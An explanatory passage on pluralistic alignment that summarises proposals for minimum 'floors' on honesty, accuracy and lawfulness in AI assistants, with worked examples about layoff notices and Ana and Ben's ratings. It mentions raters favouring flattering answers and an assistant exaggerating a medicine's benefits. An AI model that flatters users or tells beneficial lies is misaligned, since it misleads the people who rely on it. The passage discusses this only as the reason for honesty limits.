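Even a personal dial can affect others. Tsoi and Dönmez warn that a user could turn a dial away from harmlessness to get less safe responses. They leave it to the people affected to decide which trade-offs to offer. Deciding who those people are is hard. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that whose interests count is a question of governance that engineering alone can't settle. In the paper's example of predictive policing, the communities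 most affected by the system have the least power to correct it.

### Floors under some values

A floor is a minimum level of one value that must be met, however well a response does on other values. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose floors for factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Within these limits, an assistant should solve the user's problem as competently as possible, and the remaining trade-offs can depend on people's different values. If no helpful response meets all the requirements, the assistant can refuse.

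Their main reason is that people often reward responses that fall short of what they say they want. Most people say they want an honest assistant, but raters tend to favor responses that agree with them. Measuring results instead of approval doesn't solve the problem, because a lie can have good results. For example, a patient may be more likely to take a medicine if the assistant exaggerates how well it works. Kazeev and Phan conclude that honesty has to be a limit on what the assistant may do, because a large enough benefit could outweigh honesty if it were just one goal weighed against others.

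A floor can therefore override the Pareto principle. If Ana and Ben both prefer a comforting falsehood to the truth, the assistant must still not tell them the falsehood. Kazeev and Phan accept that their proposal rules out many actual preferences. Someone who thinks an assistant should serve its users' overall judgments will see this as a serious drawback.

What a floor permits also depends on where the developer sets it. With a floor of 5 for honesty, a response that scores 4.9 for honesty and 10 for kindness is unacceptable, while one that scores 5 for honesty and 0 for kindness is allowed. Kazeev and Phan admit that their choice of how strictly to enforce the floor is partly a practical compromise, because people would abandon an assistant that lectured them for requesting a sales pitch. They would let it write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Laws can also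 conflict with honesty. Where a law requires leaving information out, as the European "right to be forgotten" does, they would have the assistant comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where it can. They treat laws that require false statements separately, and say such a law may force a developer to choose between obeying it and leaving the market.

A floor still requires combining people's scores if people judge whether a response meets it. Ana's 8 and Ben's 2 for X's honesty average 5, which just meets a floor of 5, but Ben's 2 doesn't. Kazeev and Phan avoid this by relying on outside evidence. For example, a developer can check an assistant's factual claims, or test whether the confidence it expresses matches the probabilities it calculates. This works much better for honesty than for kindness, where people's reactions are most of the evidence.

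In the job cuts case, an honesty floor would rule out a notice that falsely says everyone's job is safe. The blunt and gentle notices could both be truthful, so the company would still have to choose between them. If no draft met the floor, the assistant could refuse to write one, but this would also affect everybody, since the staff would have to find out about the cuts some other way.
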